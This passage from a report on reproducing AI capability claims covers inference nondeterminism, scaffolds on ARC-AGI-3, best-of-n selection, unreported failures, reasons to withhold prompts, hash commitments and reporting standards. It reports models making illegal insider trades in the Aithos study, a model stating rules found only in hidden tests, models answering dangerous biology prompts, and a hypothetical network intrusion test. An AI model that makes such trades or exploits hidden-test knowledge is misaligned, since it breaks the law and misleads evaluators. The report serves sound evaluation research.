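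To measure the effect, the company gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company rewrote the affected operations to add numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

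The fix makes models slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version that cuts the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%. That version also lets users set a seed, a starting number for the random choices, which makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures.

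Both fixes are for people who run a model themselves, on the same hardware and software each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors also changes the answers. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because a tiny early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

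For most benchmark scores, this matters less than it may seem. Queens is part of New York City, so a grader would probably accept either answer about Feynman, and averaging over hundreds of questions cancels out many of the other differences. Someone who reruns a benchmark on a commercial service should expect a similar score but not identical text. But if a model finds a proof in only one attempt out of fifty, an outsider who copies every setting may still fail to find the proof.

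### Settings, tools and time limits

A rerun can also fail because of text or software that the outsider doesn't know about. A person who pastes a published prompt into ChatGPT also sends whatever system prompt OpenAI puts ahead of it, while a programmer who uses the model directly may send none. Tools can return different results later, as when a web search turns up a proof that wasn't online during the original run. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, leaves web search off because a search could leak its private test questions. In its testing policy, the foundation promises to declare any tool use in each model's public configuration file.

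Limits on time and length can make a model seem less capable than it is. In an earlier version of the study, Sarkar described the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu as inaccessible. The cause was probably Sarkar's own software, which recorded a connection failure whenever an answer took longer than 60 seconds. Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the models had been retired.

Sarkar then sent the same request to 11 current models. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, eight of them failed to return a usable answer, and with 8,000 tokens all 11 succeeded. One took 78 seconds, so it would still have counted as a failure under the old time limit. Reasoning models are at particular risk because they may use all their tokens before they begin to answer. If a lab published the prompt without the token limit, outsiders couldn't tell whether a model that failed lacked the ability or ran out of tokens.

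Graders can differ in how they combine results as well as in how they read an answer. Sarkar measured some models more than once on the same prompt and had to decide which measurement to keep. Two reasonable rules for deciding gave different scores for four of the eight models, and the study's main figure differed by 7 percentage points between them. The models' outputs were the same under both rules, so publishing the prompts and transcripts would not have resolved the disagreement unless Sarkar also stated the rule.

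### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The scaffold can matter more than any of these settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. At each move the model receives a grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal itself. The score depends on how many actions the model takes. A model gets 100% if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the typical person who completed that level on a first try.

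In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports both scores and a similar gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. That model's other score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary list that doesn't name the setup, though a score so far above 81.2% presumably didn't come from the standard one. The table also includes ARC Prize's figures for the earlier GPT-6 Astra:

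| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that with the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, the Provider Adapter, uses the model developer's built-in memory features. The developer's service keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

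OpenAI had argued for features like these in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold threw away the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

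GPT-6 Astra needed both its own ability and a way to remember its reasoning to score 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives too much credit to the harness (another word for scaffold). The same kind of memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only to 38.3%, though on different games, and the provider's features contain no knowledge of the puzzles.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts features that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test, but rules out scaffolds that contain knowledge about the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he thinks it could be unfair for companies to use different settings, but considers it acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard setup, which puts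 every model under the same conditions, and the adapter, which is closer to what customers use.

The choice of setup can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard scaffold but apparently trails it by 2 with the memory features, which a reader who sees only one score per model would not know. ARC Prize's summary list gives GPT-6.2 a score of 100.00%, again without naming the setup, and gives GPT-5.6 a score of 7.78%, which came from the official scaffold. The list makes the progress between July and November look like 92 points, but it was about 63 on the standard scaffold.

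The headline in The Decoder's report compares scores from two different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 comes from a separate set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private. The two models also used different software, so nobody can tell from these numbers which was better.

Some of the variation is probably chance. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort, and five of the scores were between 96.7% and 98.6%. The sixth, which was not at the highest level, was the 99.9% that OpenAI put in its announcement. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so OpenAI announced the best of six similar results. The difference is small here, but it would matter when comparing models with close scores.

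ARC Prize publishes its testing software, model settings and replays of individual games, so outsiders can rerun the public games and watch what a model did in the others. Its rules are less reliable for estimating the budget, because they limit a run on the semi-private games to $10,000, while ARC Prize reports costs of $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra. With the adapter, OpenAI's service feeds reasoning back to the model during the task. That reasoning is part of the prompt, but ARC Prize can't see it, so nobody outside OpenAI could publish the full prompt for the 100% score.

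### Choosing among outputs

A lab can run a model several times and report only the best output. Its score can also depend on the scaffold. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold called Schema, in which the model writes each game's rules as a computer program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% on the official scaffold and 38.3% on OpenAI's.

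Part of that score comes from selection. Zeng and colleagues first ran GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower reasoning setting. If it scored below 80 on a game, they reran the game at the highest setting and kept the better score. They used the same rule for their best result, 99%, but with Claude Opus 4.8 for the first run and Claude Fable 5 for the second, so that figure measures the two models and the selection rule together. Zeng and colleagues disclose the rule. If they hadn't, a reader would assume that one model had played each game once, and a rerun on that assumption would probably give a lower score.

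A lab can fairly report the best of many attempts if a user could pick it out too. Someone who asks for a proof a hundred times can run all the answers through Lean and keep the one that passes, so a lab that does this is reporting a result its customers could get. Choosing the attempt with the highest benchmark score requires the answer key or a game's scoring rule, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. In both cases, readers need to know how many attempts the lab discarded.

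### Why labs should report their failures

OpenAI put the cost of each of its ten August results at less than $2,000, but left out the failures. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that OpenAI tried around 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. If the rumour is right and each failure also cost $2,000, OpenAI would have spent about $1 million, or $100,000 for each success. Both prices would be accurate, but a mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a new problem should go by the $100,000 figure.

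In October OpenAI did say how many problems it tried. It published results on 372 of about 4,000, or 9.3%. This is not a clean success rate, because OpenAI filtered the results by significance before publishing, so the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI left out. But OpenAI counts only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, which is 5.9% of those it tried. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with one of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Rates this far apart depend as much on how people chose the problems as on the model.

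To fix this, a lab would have to write down its list of problems before it starts and then report what happened to each one, including those it considers too minor to publish. It could mark the minor ones, and readers could then work out the rate for whichever kind of problem interests them.

### How many attempts a rerun needs

The success rate also determines how strongly a failed rerun counts against the original result. If a model solves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

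If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an outsider who tries ten times has only an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing a success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 149 attempts, the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is below 0.05.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
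| 25% | 6% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence against a claimed result, because even a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. If each attempt costs the $100 to $1,000 that Leech and colleagues estimated for an average October result, 149 attempts would cost about $15,000 to $149,000, which few mathematicians could pay to check somebody else's claim.

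The p in this formula is the success rate for repeated attempts at one problem, which can be very different from a lab's rate over many problems. If OpenAI's model really solved ten problems out of 500, it may have had a 2% chance on every problem, or it may be able to solve those ten almost every time and the other 490 never. Only repeated attempts at the same problem can distinguish the two. OpenAI made such attempts at the unit distance problem, and its internal model succeeded about half the time at the largest compute budget. Outsiders with that model and the same budget would almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts.

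The same arithmetic weakens a lab's claim that a model can't do something dangerous. In the invented test, a model failed in all 20 attempts to break into a company network. A model with a 5% success rate would fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time, but an attacker who let it try 100 times would have a 99.4% chance of getting in. Twenty failures are reasonably good evidence only that the success rate is below about 14%, since at that rate a run of 20 failures would occur about one time in 20. The attempts also may not be independent. If the scaffold is missing a necessary tool, every attempt will fail for that reason, and a thousand more attempts wouldn't show whether the model could succeed with the tool.

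### The minimum records for each kind of claim

To reproduce any capability claim, outsiders need the exact model version, the test date, the full prompt, the scaffold, the sampling settings, and the limits on time, length and money. They also need the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among outputs, the grader, the raw outputs, and anything else the particular claim requires.

| Claim | Additional records | What outsiders could then do |
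|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The version of the questions, the result of every attempt on each question, the rule for combining results, and the scores from any other prompts or settings that the lab tried | Regrade the answers, rerun the test if the model is available, and see whether the lab reported its best result or a typical one |
| Single achievement, such as a proof | Every message from a person, notes from earlier attempts, the output before anyone edited it, the computing used, the number of attempts at this problem, and the list of other problems tried | Check the result, see what people contributed, and estimate how many attempts a rerun would need |
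| Finding that a model can't do something | The prompts and scaffolds that the lab tried, a count of refusals, timeouts and software errors separate from other failures, and evidence that the task can be solved with the tools provided | Judge whether the lab tried hard enough, look for a broken setup, and calculate which success rates the failures rule out |

Most of what is needed to reproduce a result already exists as files on the lab's computers, because the scaffold needs the prompt and settings to run and can save the outputs. The list of abandoned attempts is most likely to be missing, since people have to decide to keep it before they know which attempt will succeed. The raw outputs matter most if the lab retires the model or never releases it. Sarkar's main results come from 20 to 22 prompts, and ten weeks later the saved outputs were the only way to re-examine half of the models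 in the ranking.

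## Reasons to withhold prompts and ways to release them in part

A lab that withholds a prompt usually has a reason other than the effort of publishing it. The four main reasons are that published test questions can end up in training data, prompts for tests of dangerous abilities could help people misuse a model, prompts and scaffolds can have commercial value, and a benchmark's owner may forbid release. Each reason applies much more to some parts of a prompt than to others, so a lab can often publish the rest.

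### Test questions in training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways test questions get into training data: developers collect the benchmark's files along with the rest of the web, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, collections of practice questions include them, and developers add them on purpose to raise a score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of memorized test questions from four public base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, that were not in its prompt. It did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises,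 and for 35% of the main GPQA set. In one exercise it even reproduced a typo, "examble". When the researchers marked every such question wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. That correction is harsh, because a model might also have been able to solve a question it had memorized, but two of the other models lost less than 2 points under it.

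The leaked material consisted of task texts and answers. A model trained on the flask question and its answer can write C without doing any chemistry, while training on the template only teaches it how to lay out an answer. Practice with the format might raise a score slightly, but a tester can reword a template in minutes, while experts may need months to write a new set of hard questions. Worked examples are also safe to publish, as long as they don't come from the test.

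A lab can divide its grader in the same way, publishing how it compares answers but keeping the answer key and hidden tests private. This avoids adding to the problem of models knowing what is in hidden tests. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one task.

Keeping questions private also gives a test only limited protection. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways for a model to get answers it didn't work out, and find that a private test set prevents only one, leaked questions. A model may also have read the documents the questions came from, or learned about later events that give the answer away. It may have practised on so many similar questions that it no longer needs the intended reasoning, or it may find the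 answer during the test, for example on the web.

SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from bug reports and fixes that were already public, so even if the benchmark had been secret from the start, models could have learned the fixes from the original software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) shows Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproducing details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone.

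Contamination is hardly a reason to withhold a prompt about a famous open problem. The cycle double cover conjecture was in the literature long before OpenAI put it in a prompt, and later models can learn the answer from the published proof even if the prompt is withheld.

### The Aithos study

Publishing a safety test might also change how later models behave on it. Libert and Henselmans (2026) tested this in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, a study for the Aithos Foundation. They used a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer and two colleagues published in November 2023, in which a model under pressure gets the chance to trade shares illegally on inside information and should refuse. Libert and Henselmans made 200 rewordings meant to keep the same meaning, in four groups of 50: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They gave each version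 to eight models 100 times and measured how often each model made the illegal trade.

| Model | How often it made the illegal trade |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never |
| LLaMA 2 | More often with longer prompts; the published wording did not stand out |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Most often with the published wording and others of similar length |
| Qwen 3 | About 31% with the published wording, similar rates at similar lengths, and close to zero with much shorter or much longer versions |
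| LLaMA 3.3 | Over 85% with the published wording, about 1% with much shorter versions, and high but variable rates with the rest |

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos Foundation's full write-up, suggests that Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 may have become oversensitive to this scenario because it was in their training data, but the results don't establish this. Some of the older models also did worst on prompts close to the published wording, although their training data apparently predates its publication. For those models, Aithos Foundation proposes that the original wording happens to be very good at provoking the illegal trade. That could explain the newer models' results too, especially since researchers who want to demonstrate bad behaviour have reason to pick a scenario that produces it. Qwen 3 also did about as badly on rewordings of similar length, so the length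 or amount of detail may matter more than any memory of the text.

The study also covers only one scenario, and some of the training dates are community estimates. To isolate the effect of publication, someone would have to train the same model with and without the scenario. A shorter version of the study, *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, calls the cause an open question. It also mentions that the original dataset contained a canary string, a unique marker that developers can search for to remove a document from their training data.

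The experiment is good evidence that a single published scenario can give a misleading picture of a model, but weak evidence that publication is the cause. Even if it is, the harm comes from publishing the scenario, which is task text, so a lab could still publish its system prompt, settings and grading rule.

### Private questions with a public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that benchmark owners should keep a test's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method for combining results into a score. The design is an account of what the test should measure, with evidence that it does so. Their main precedent is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but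 publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT, because a student remembers only a few questions, while testing a commercial model means sending every question to the company that runs it, which could keep them and train on them. Withholding the questions from the public therefore does little to stop a lab that wants to cheat, though it does prevent them from accidentally entering training data through the web.

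Private tests also require readers to trust the owner. Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL, also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that Scale's test tasks may resemble the data its clients have bought. NIST also keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret, but it has no commercial stake in the results.

Their proposal keeps too much private. They want to hide scoring rules because companies can optimize for a known formula, and they cite Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers from two models. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the best. But Meta could have done the same with a secret formula, since it only needed to see the scores. Secret rules would also hide formatting errors like the one that apparently made Yi-34B-Chat score below chance.

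The prompt template is harder to classify as content or design. Truong and colleagues list prompts under content, but they also praise HELM's standardized prompt format as part of its public design. They want to hide content mainly to stop models from memorizing answers. A template contains no answers, so it fits better with the design.

### Misuse

In tests of dangerous abilities, the questions themselves can be harmful, because an expert's question can show a malicious person which part of a plan is difficult and what to ask about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who publish studies of AI help with weapons development may also inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often test models on similar but harmless procedures instead.

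*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions. It has 398 prompts that models should refuse for ordinary users. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a substantive answer to 379 of them, so anyone with the list could get answers to nearly all of it from one public model. Marshall and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct. They offer the data on request to organizations with a track record in AI safety research, and they kept some prompts back to detect whether developers later train on the rest.

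They also withhold the name of one topic because most of the 52 models they tested answered every question on it. But they do report that this topic accounted for 42–45% of the prompts that the four best models wrongly answered.

The same paper shows that a lab can describe its tests in detail without releasing a hazardous question. Marshall and colleagues explain that they gave each model a single question with no tools, worked examples or request to reason step by step, ran every prompt ten times, and used three other models to judge whether an answer was a refusal. Details like these can change a result. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, used private tests of chemical and biological knowledge and noted that the system prompt affected performance. A lab could publish such a system prompt and keep every question private, unless the system prompt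 itself contains hazardous information.

The hardest case is a prompt or scaffold that makes a model much better at a dangerous task, because an attacker could use it directly. An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI labs, divides information about biological tests into three levels. The public would get the general method and an example question with hazardous details removed. Trusted experts and government agencies would also get details of scaffolds and extra training. Private datasets and specific weaknesses would go only to those who need them to make decisions.

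Frontier Model Forum reports that the experts it consulted disagreed about scaffolds. Many want labs to publish them, and some want more openness in general when a lab claims that a model can't do something. Outsiders need to know how hard the lab tried. If the model failed even with the best scaffold, publishing that scaffold gives an attacker little immediate help, though it might work with a stronger model later.

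The case for withholding these questions rests on expert judgment rather than on records of harm from published prompts. Relying on that judgment is sensible when the harm could be a pandemic, but it doesn't justify keeping the findings secret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI can help people with little biology training perform as well as experts or better. The researchers defend publishing this result by arguing that concealing it would make it harder to develop safeguards in time.

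### Commercial value and ownership

A good scaffold can be very valuable, as Schema's score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests, and a competitor who read it could copy it. Even showing it only to evaluators carries some risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several labs could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

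But a lab that announces a score invites customers to rely on it. If the scaffold isn't part of the product, the score measures a system they can't buy. If it is, the lab can keep the code secret and publish the score with and without the scaffold, so readers can see how much the scaffold contributed.

The commercial case for withholding is weaker for the prompt alone. OpenAI published the system prompt behind GPT-4.1's best coding score and the full prompt for the cycle double cover problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have also more or less released the documents that set out the values they train their models to follow, according to the AI Futures Project, which found them "pretty boring". Those documents concern behaviour, so they are weak evidence of what a performance-boosting prompt might be worth. But the commercial objection doesn't apply to a prompt that contains little beyond its task.

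Sometimes a lab isn't free to publish its prompts in full. CAIS and SecureBio's request form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, requires applicants to agree not to share a collection of biology papers beyond a named list of collaborators without permission. Researchers use the papers to test whether a model can be made to forget dangerous knowledge. Other restrictions protect third parties. HELM's medical tests, for example, leave out some items to keep patient information confidential.

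These terms normally cover only the owner's material. The lab can still publish the system prompt, template and tool descriptions it wrote and name the version of the benchmark, so that the owner can rerun the test. A lab that pays for a new benchmark, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, could also negotiate permission to publish some of the questions.

### What partial releases let outsiders check

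If a lab publishes the template without the questions, readers can look for hints, unusual answer formats and special help, such as the warning about hidden tests in GPT-4.1's prompt. They can also run the template on their own questions, but they can't tell whether the original questions were good.

Sample questions help outsiders interpret a lab's results. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks are the only biological tests in use whose reported results are clearly interpretable from outside, because they usually come with example questions to analyse. A lab might pick flattering examples, though, so an outsider should choose them at random.

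The sample also has to be large enough to be likely to include any flawed tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified checked only 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which a model had often failed, and found serious flaws in about 82. A single task drawn at random from the 500 would have a 16% chance of being one of those 82, while a random sample of ten would have about an 84% chance of including at least one. Noticing the flaw would be harder than drawing a flawed task, since the audit had at least six engineers review each task it checked.

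Redacted text shows how a prompt is organized and how much the lab removed, but readers can't tell whether a black bar covers the name of a virus or a hint to the model. A lab can label each gap, for instance "name of organism, two words", and let an outside expert confirm the labels. Redaction works poorly when the hazard lies in the overall plan rather than in particular words.

Delayed release suits single-use exams. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an event with rules announced in advance and secret tasks. Developers submit their models, one team runs them all on the same software, and the organizers then publish the tasks and the software. Anyone can then check the tasks and the grading, but the next event needs new tasks. A model can also disappear before a long delay ends. The Frontier Model Forum mentions 12 months as a possible wait before sharing details of a weakness, but most of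 the models in Sarkar's study disappeared within weeks of the tests. The lab should therefore release its saved outputs with the prompt.

Outside evaluators can see more than any public release would show, including the questions, the scaffold and the failed attempts. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting the lab's secrets with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. Evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which both test models for dangerous behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Reading prompts and transcripts requires less access than a full safety test. But the public still has to trust the evaluators, who may depend on the lab for future work and may not be free to publish everything they found.

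### Committing to a prompt with a hash

A lab can also keep a prompt private now and prove later that it hasn't changed it, using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can calculate the string from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its string or to find two texts with the same string.

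Suppose a lab wants to keep a prompt secret for a year:

1. It saves the exact prompt, m, before the run.
2. It generates a long random number, r, and keeps it secret.
3. It joins the two and calculates c = Hash(m‖r), where ‖ means "followed by".
4. It publishes c, with the date, somewhere it can't alter the record afterward.
5. It runs the model and announces the result.
6. A year later it publishes m and r.
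7. Anyone can calculate Hash(m‖r) and compare it with c.

If the strings match, the lab had fixed the text by the date it published c, because changing even a comma would break the match. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties this relies on. The commitment is hiding, meaning c reveals nothing about the prompt, and binding, meaning the lab can't later produce a different prompt that fits c.

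The random number stops people from guessing the prompt. Without it, if the prompt was "Solve this problem please", someone could hash a few thousand likely prompts and find the one that matches. Guessing is even easier with very short texts. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same method to make evaluators commit to their scores before they see anyone else's. Scores from 0 to 100 with one decimal place have only 1,001 possible values, so without the random number a computer could try them all instantly.

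A match doesn't prove that the lab gave this prompt to the model. The lab could commit to a plain problem statement, run the model on a prompt that includes the key lemma, and reveal the plain statement a year later. It could also commit to ten prompts and reveal only the one that makes it look best. Readers can guard against that if the lab numbers its commitments in a public list and promises to open all of them.

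To show which text the model received, the lab needs evidence about the run itself. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes two methods for proving that a computer carried out a particular calculation. One uses secure hardware and runs at close to normal speed, but it requires trust in the hardware. The other uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. This gives stronger guarantees but needs far more computing power, so it would probably be impractical for a run like OpenAI's 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. More simply, an outside evaluator could watch the run and check the prompt against c.

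Commitments also help record failures. If OpenAI had published a hash of its list of about 4,000 problems before the October run, it could have kept the list secret from competitors and later proved that it hadn't dropped any. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording commitments for benchmark testing on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. For a single lab, a dated post in an independent archive would work nearly as well.

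| Form of release | What it reveals | What it protects | Whom the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template without questions | Instructions, answer format, general hints | Test questions and answers | The lab, that it used this template; the benchmark's owner, that the questions are sound |
| Sample questions | The kind and difficulty of the tasks | The remaining questions | Whoever chose the sample |
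| Redacted text | The prompt's structure and harmless parts | Hazardous or confidential details | Whoever decided what to remove |
| Delayed release | Everything, after a wait | Questions still in use, and commercial secrets for a time | The lab, that it will publish and that the text is the original |
| Access for outside evaluators | Potentially everything, but only to them | Everything, from the public | The evaluators, and the lab for anything it didn't show them |
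| Hash now, prompt later | Nothing at first, then the full prompt | The prompt until release | The lab, that it used this text and will reveal it |

A lab can combine these forms. For a private biology test, it could publish the system prompt and template with its announcement, along with a hash of the full question set. An evaluator who had watched the run could confirm that the questions matched the hash and pick a few harmless ones at random for publication. The public would never see the rest, but the lab couldn't quietly replace a question after someone criticized the result.

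## What reporting standards require and what labs disclose

Several groups have published standards for reporting AI tests since 2025. A lab could follow most of them without publishing a single prompt in full, because there are different ways to report a prompt. For the invented science test, a lab could publish:

- a description, such as "We gave the model two worked examples and told it to reason step by step"
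- an example prompt, with everything the model received for the flask question
- the full text, meaning the same for all 200 questions, or the template and the questions separately

A reader with only the description wouldn't know that an answer had to follow the word "Answer:" to earn credit, or what the two worked examples were. The example prompt would show both. Readers of this test would learn nearly as much from it as from the full text, because only the question changes between prompts. They would learn much less if the testers had written new instructions for each task, especially since the lab would choose which prompt to show.

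### What the standards ask for

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Most criteria have a minimum, which earns partial credit, and a stricter version for full credit. To reach the minimum on elicitation, a lab must "briefly describe how models were prompted", and say how it sampled answers and whether it used tools or a scaffold. For full credit it must also explain how it designed the prompts, report the temperature and the limits on time or tokens, and give "(if possible) examples of the prompts used", but it never has to publish the full prompts.

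STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes sample passages about an imaginary model to show labs what good reporting looks like. The passage on elicitation gives the token limit, the tools, the staff hours and the model's assigned role of senior research scientist, but it doesn't quote a prompt. The passage on automated grading quotes the grader's instructions in full, with blanks for the question, the response and the reference answer. A lab that copied these samples would publish its grading prompt but not the prompt it gave the model under test. This may be because a prompt that gets a model to help with dangerous biology is more sensitive than grading instructions. If a lab has to leave out hazardous details, STREAM lets it show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

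Another STREAM criterion requires a lab to report results under other test conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that it ran no such tests. This covers only major variations that matter for safety, so a lab that tried ten wordings of a prompt could probably report just one of the ten scores.

*EvalCards* is stricter about the prompt text. Its format links each score to a prompting configuration, "with the underlying prompts available", but leaves little room for the prompts themselves. In the sample card for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the entry for a set of school mathematics problems is "85.1 (8-Shot CoT)". This means the prompt had eight worked examples and asked for a chain of thought. Two labs could use the same label for prompts with different examples and instructions, so the card only describes the prompts unless it links to them.

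Governments have mostly written guidance for outside testers. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Best Practice* advises testers who revise a prompt between runs to "document each iteration", including the reason for each change and its effect on the results. If testers published that record, readers could see whether a score was the best of several attempts. The network says the record should let others judge whether the final set-up was a fair test, which suggests that it expects testers to share the record.

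The network also explains why testers shouldn't always give every model the same prompt. They should hold the grading rules constant in any comparison. But a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what it can do, so testers measuring capability may need a different prompt for each model. Readers then can't assume that the models got the same instructions, and they need the prompts more than they would in a test with one fixed template.

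The guidance leaves out some of the most important tests. It doesn't cover agents in detail, and it excludes tests of safeguards and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Prompt wording seems to have large effects on the results of this last kind of test.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, belongs to the network through its AI safety institute. Its broader post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says testers should report any settings that could affect the results, such as the temperature and the "system or user prompts included in the context window". (The context window is the text a model can take into account at once.) They should also disclose the prompt and version of any model used as a judge. The natural reading is that readers should get the prompts themselves, though a lab could argue that the post asks only for "relevant information" about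 them. ISED wants openness by default, with exceptions for hazardous material, methods of attack and test questions that could end up in training data.

In the United States, NIST released a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The international network was still citing the draft in July. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) summarizes its main recommendations: testers should define what they want to measure, make results comparable, report statistical uncertainty and be careful about giving models internet access. The summary doesn't list publishing prompts among them. NIST has also begun work on templates for public documents about AI systems and released a draft in July, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026).

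| Standard | Words about prompts | What would satisfy them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, minimum | "briefly describe how models were prompted" | A description | Voluntary |
| STREAM, full credit | "(if possible) examples of the prompts used" | An example prompt, or a good reason for leaving it out | Voluntary |
| *EvalCards* | "with the underlying prompts available" | The full text | Voluntary |
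| International network | "document each iteration" | A record of each change to the prompt | Voluntary |
| ISED | "system or user prompts included in the context window" | Probably the full text | Voluntary |

The mathematicians who advised on AI-generated proofs asked for the prompts outright, but no lab has to follow their recommendations either.

### What European law adds

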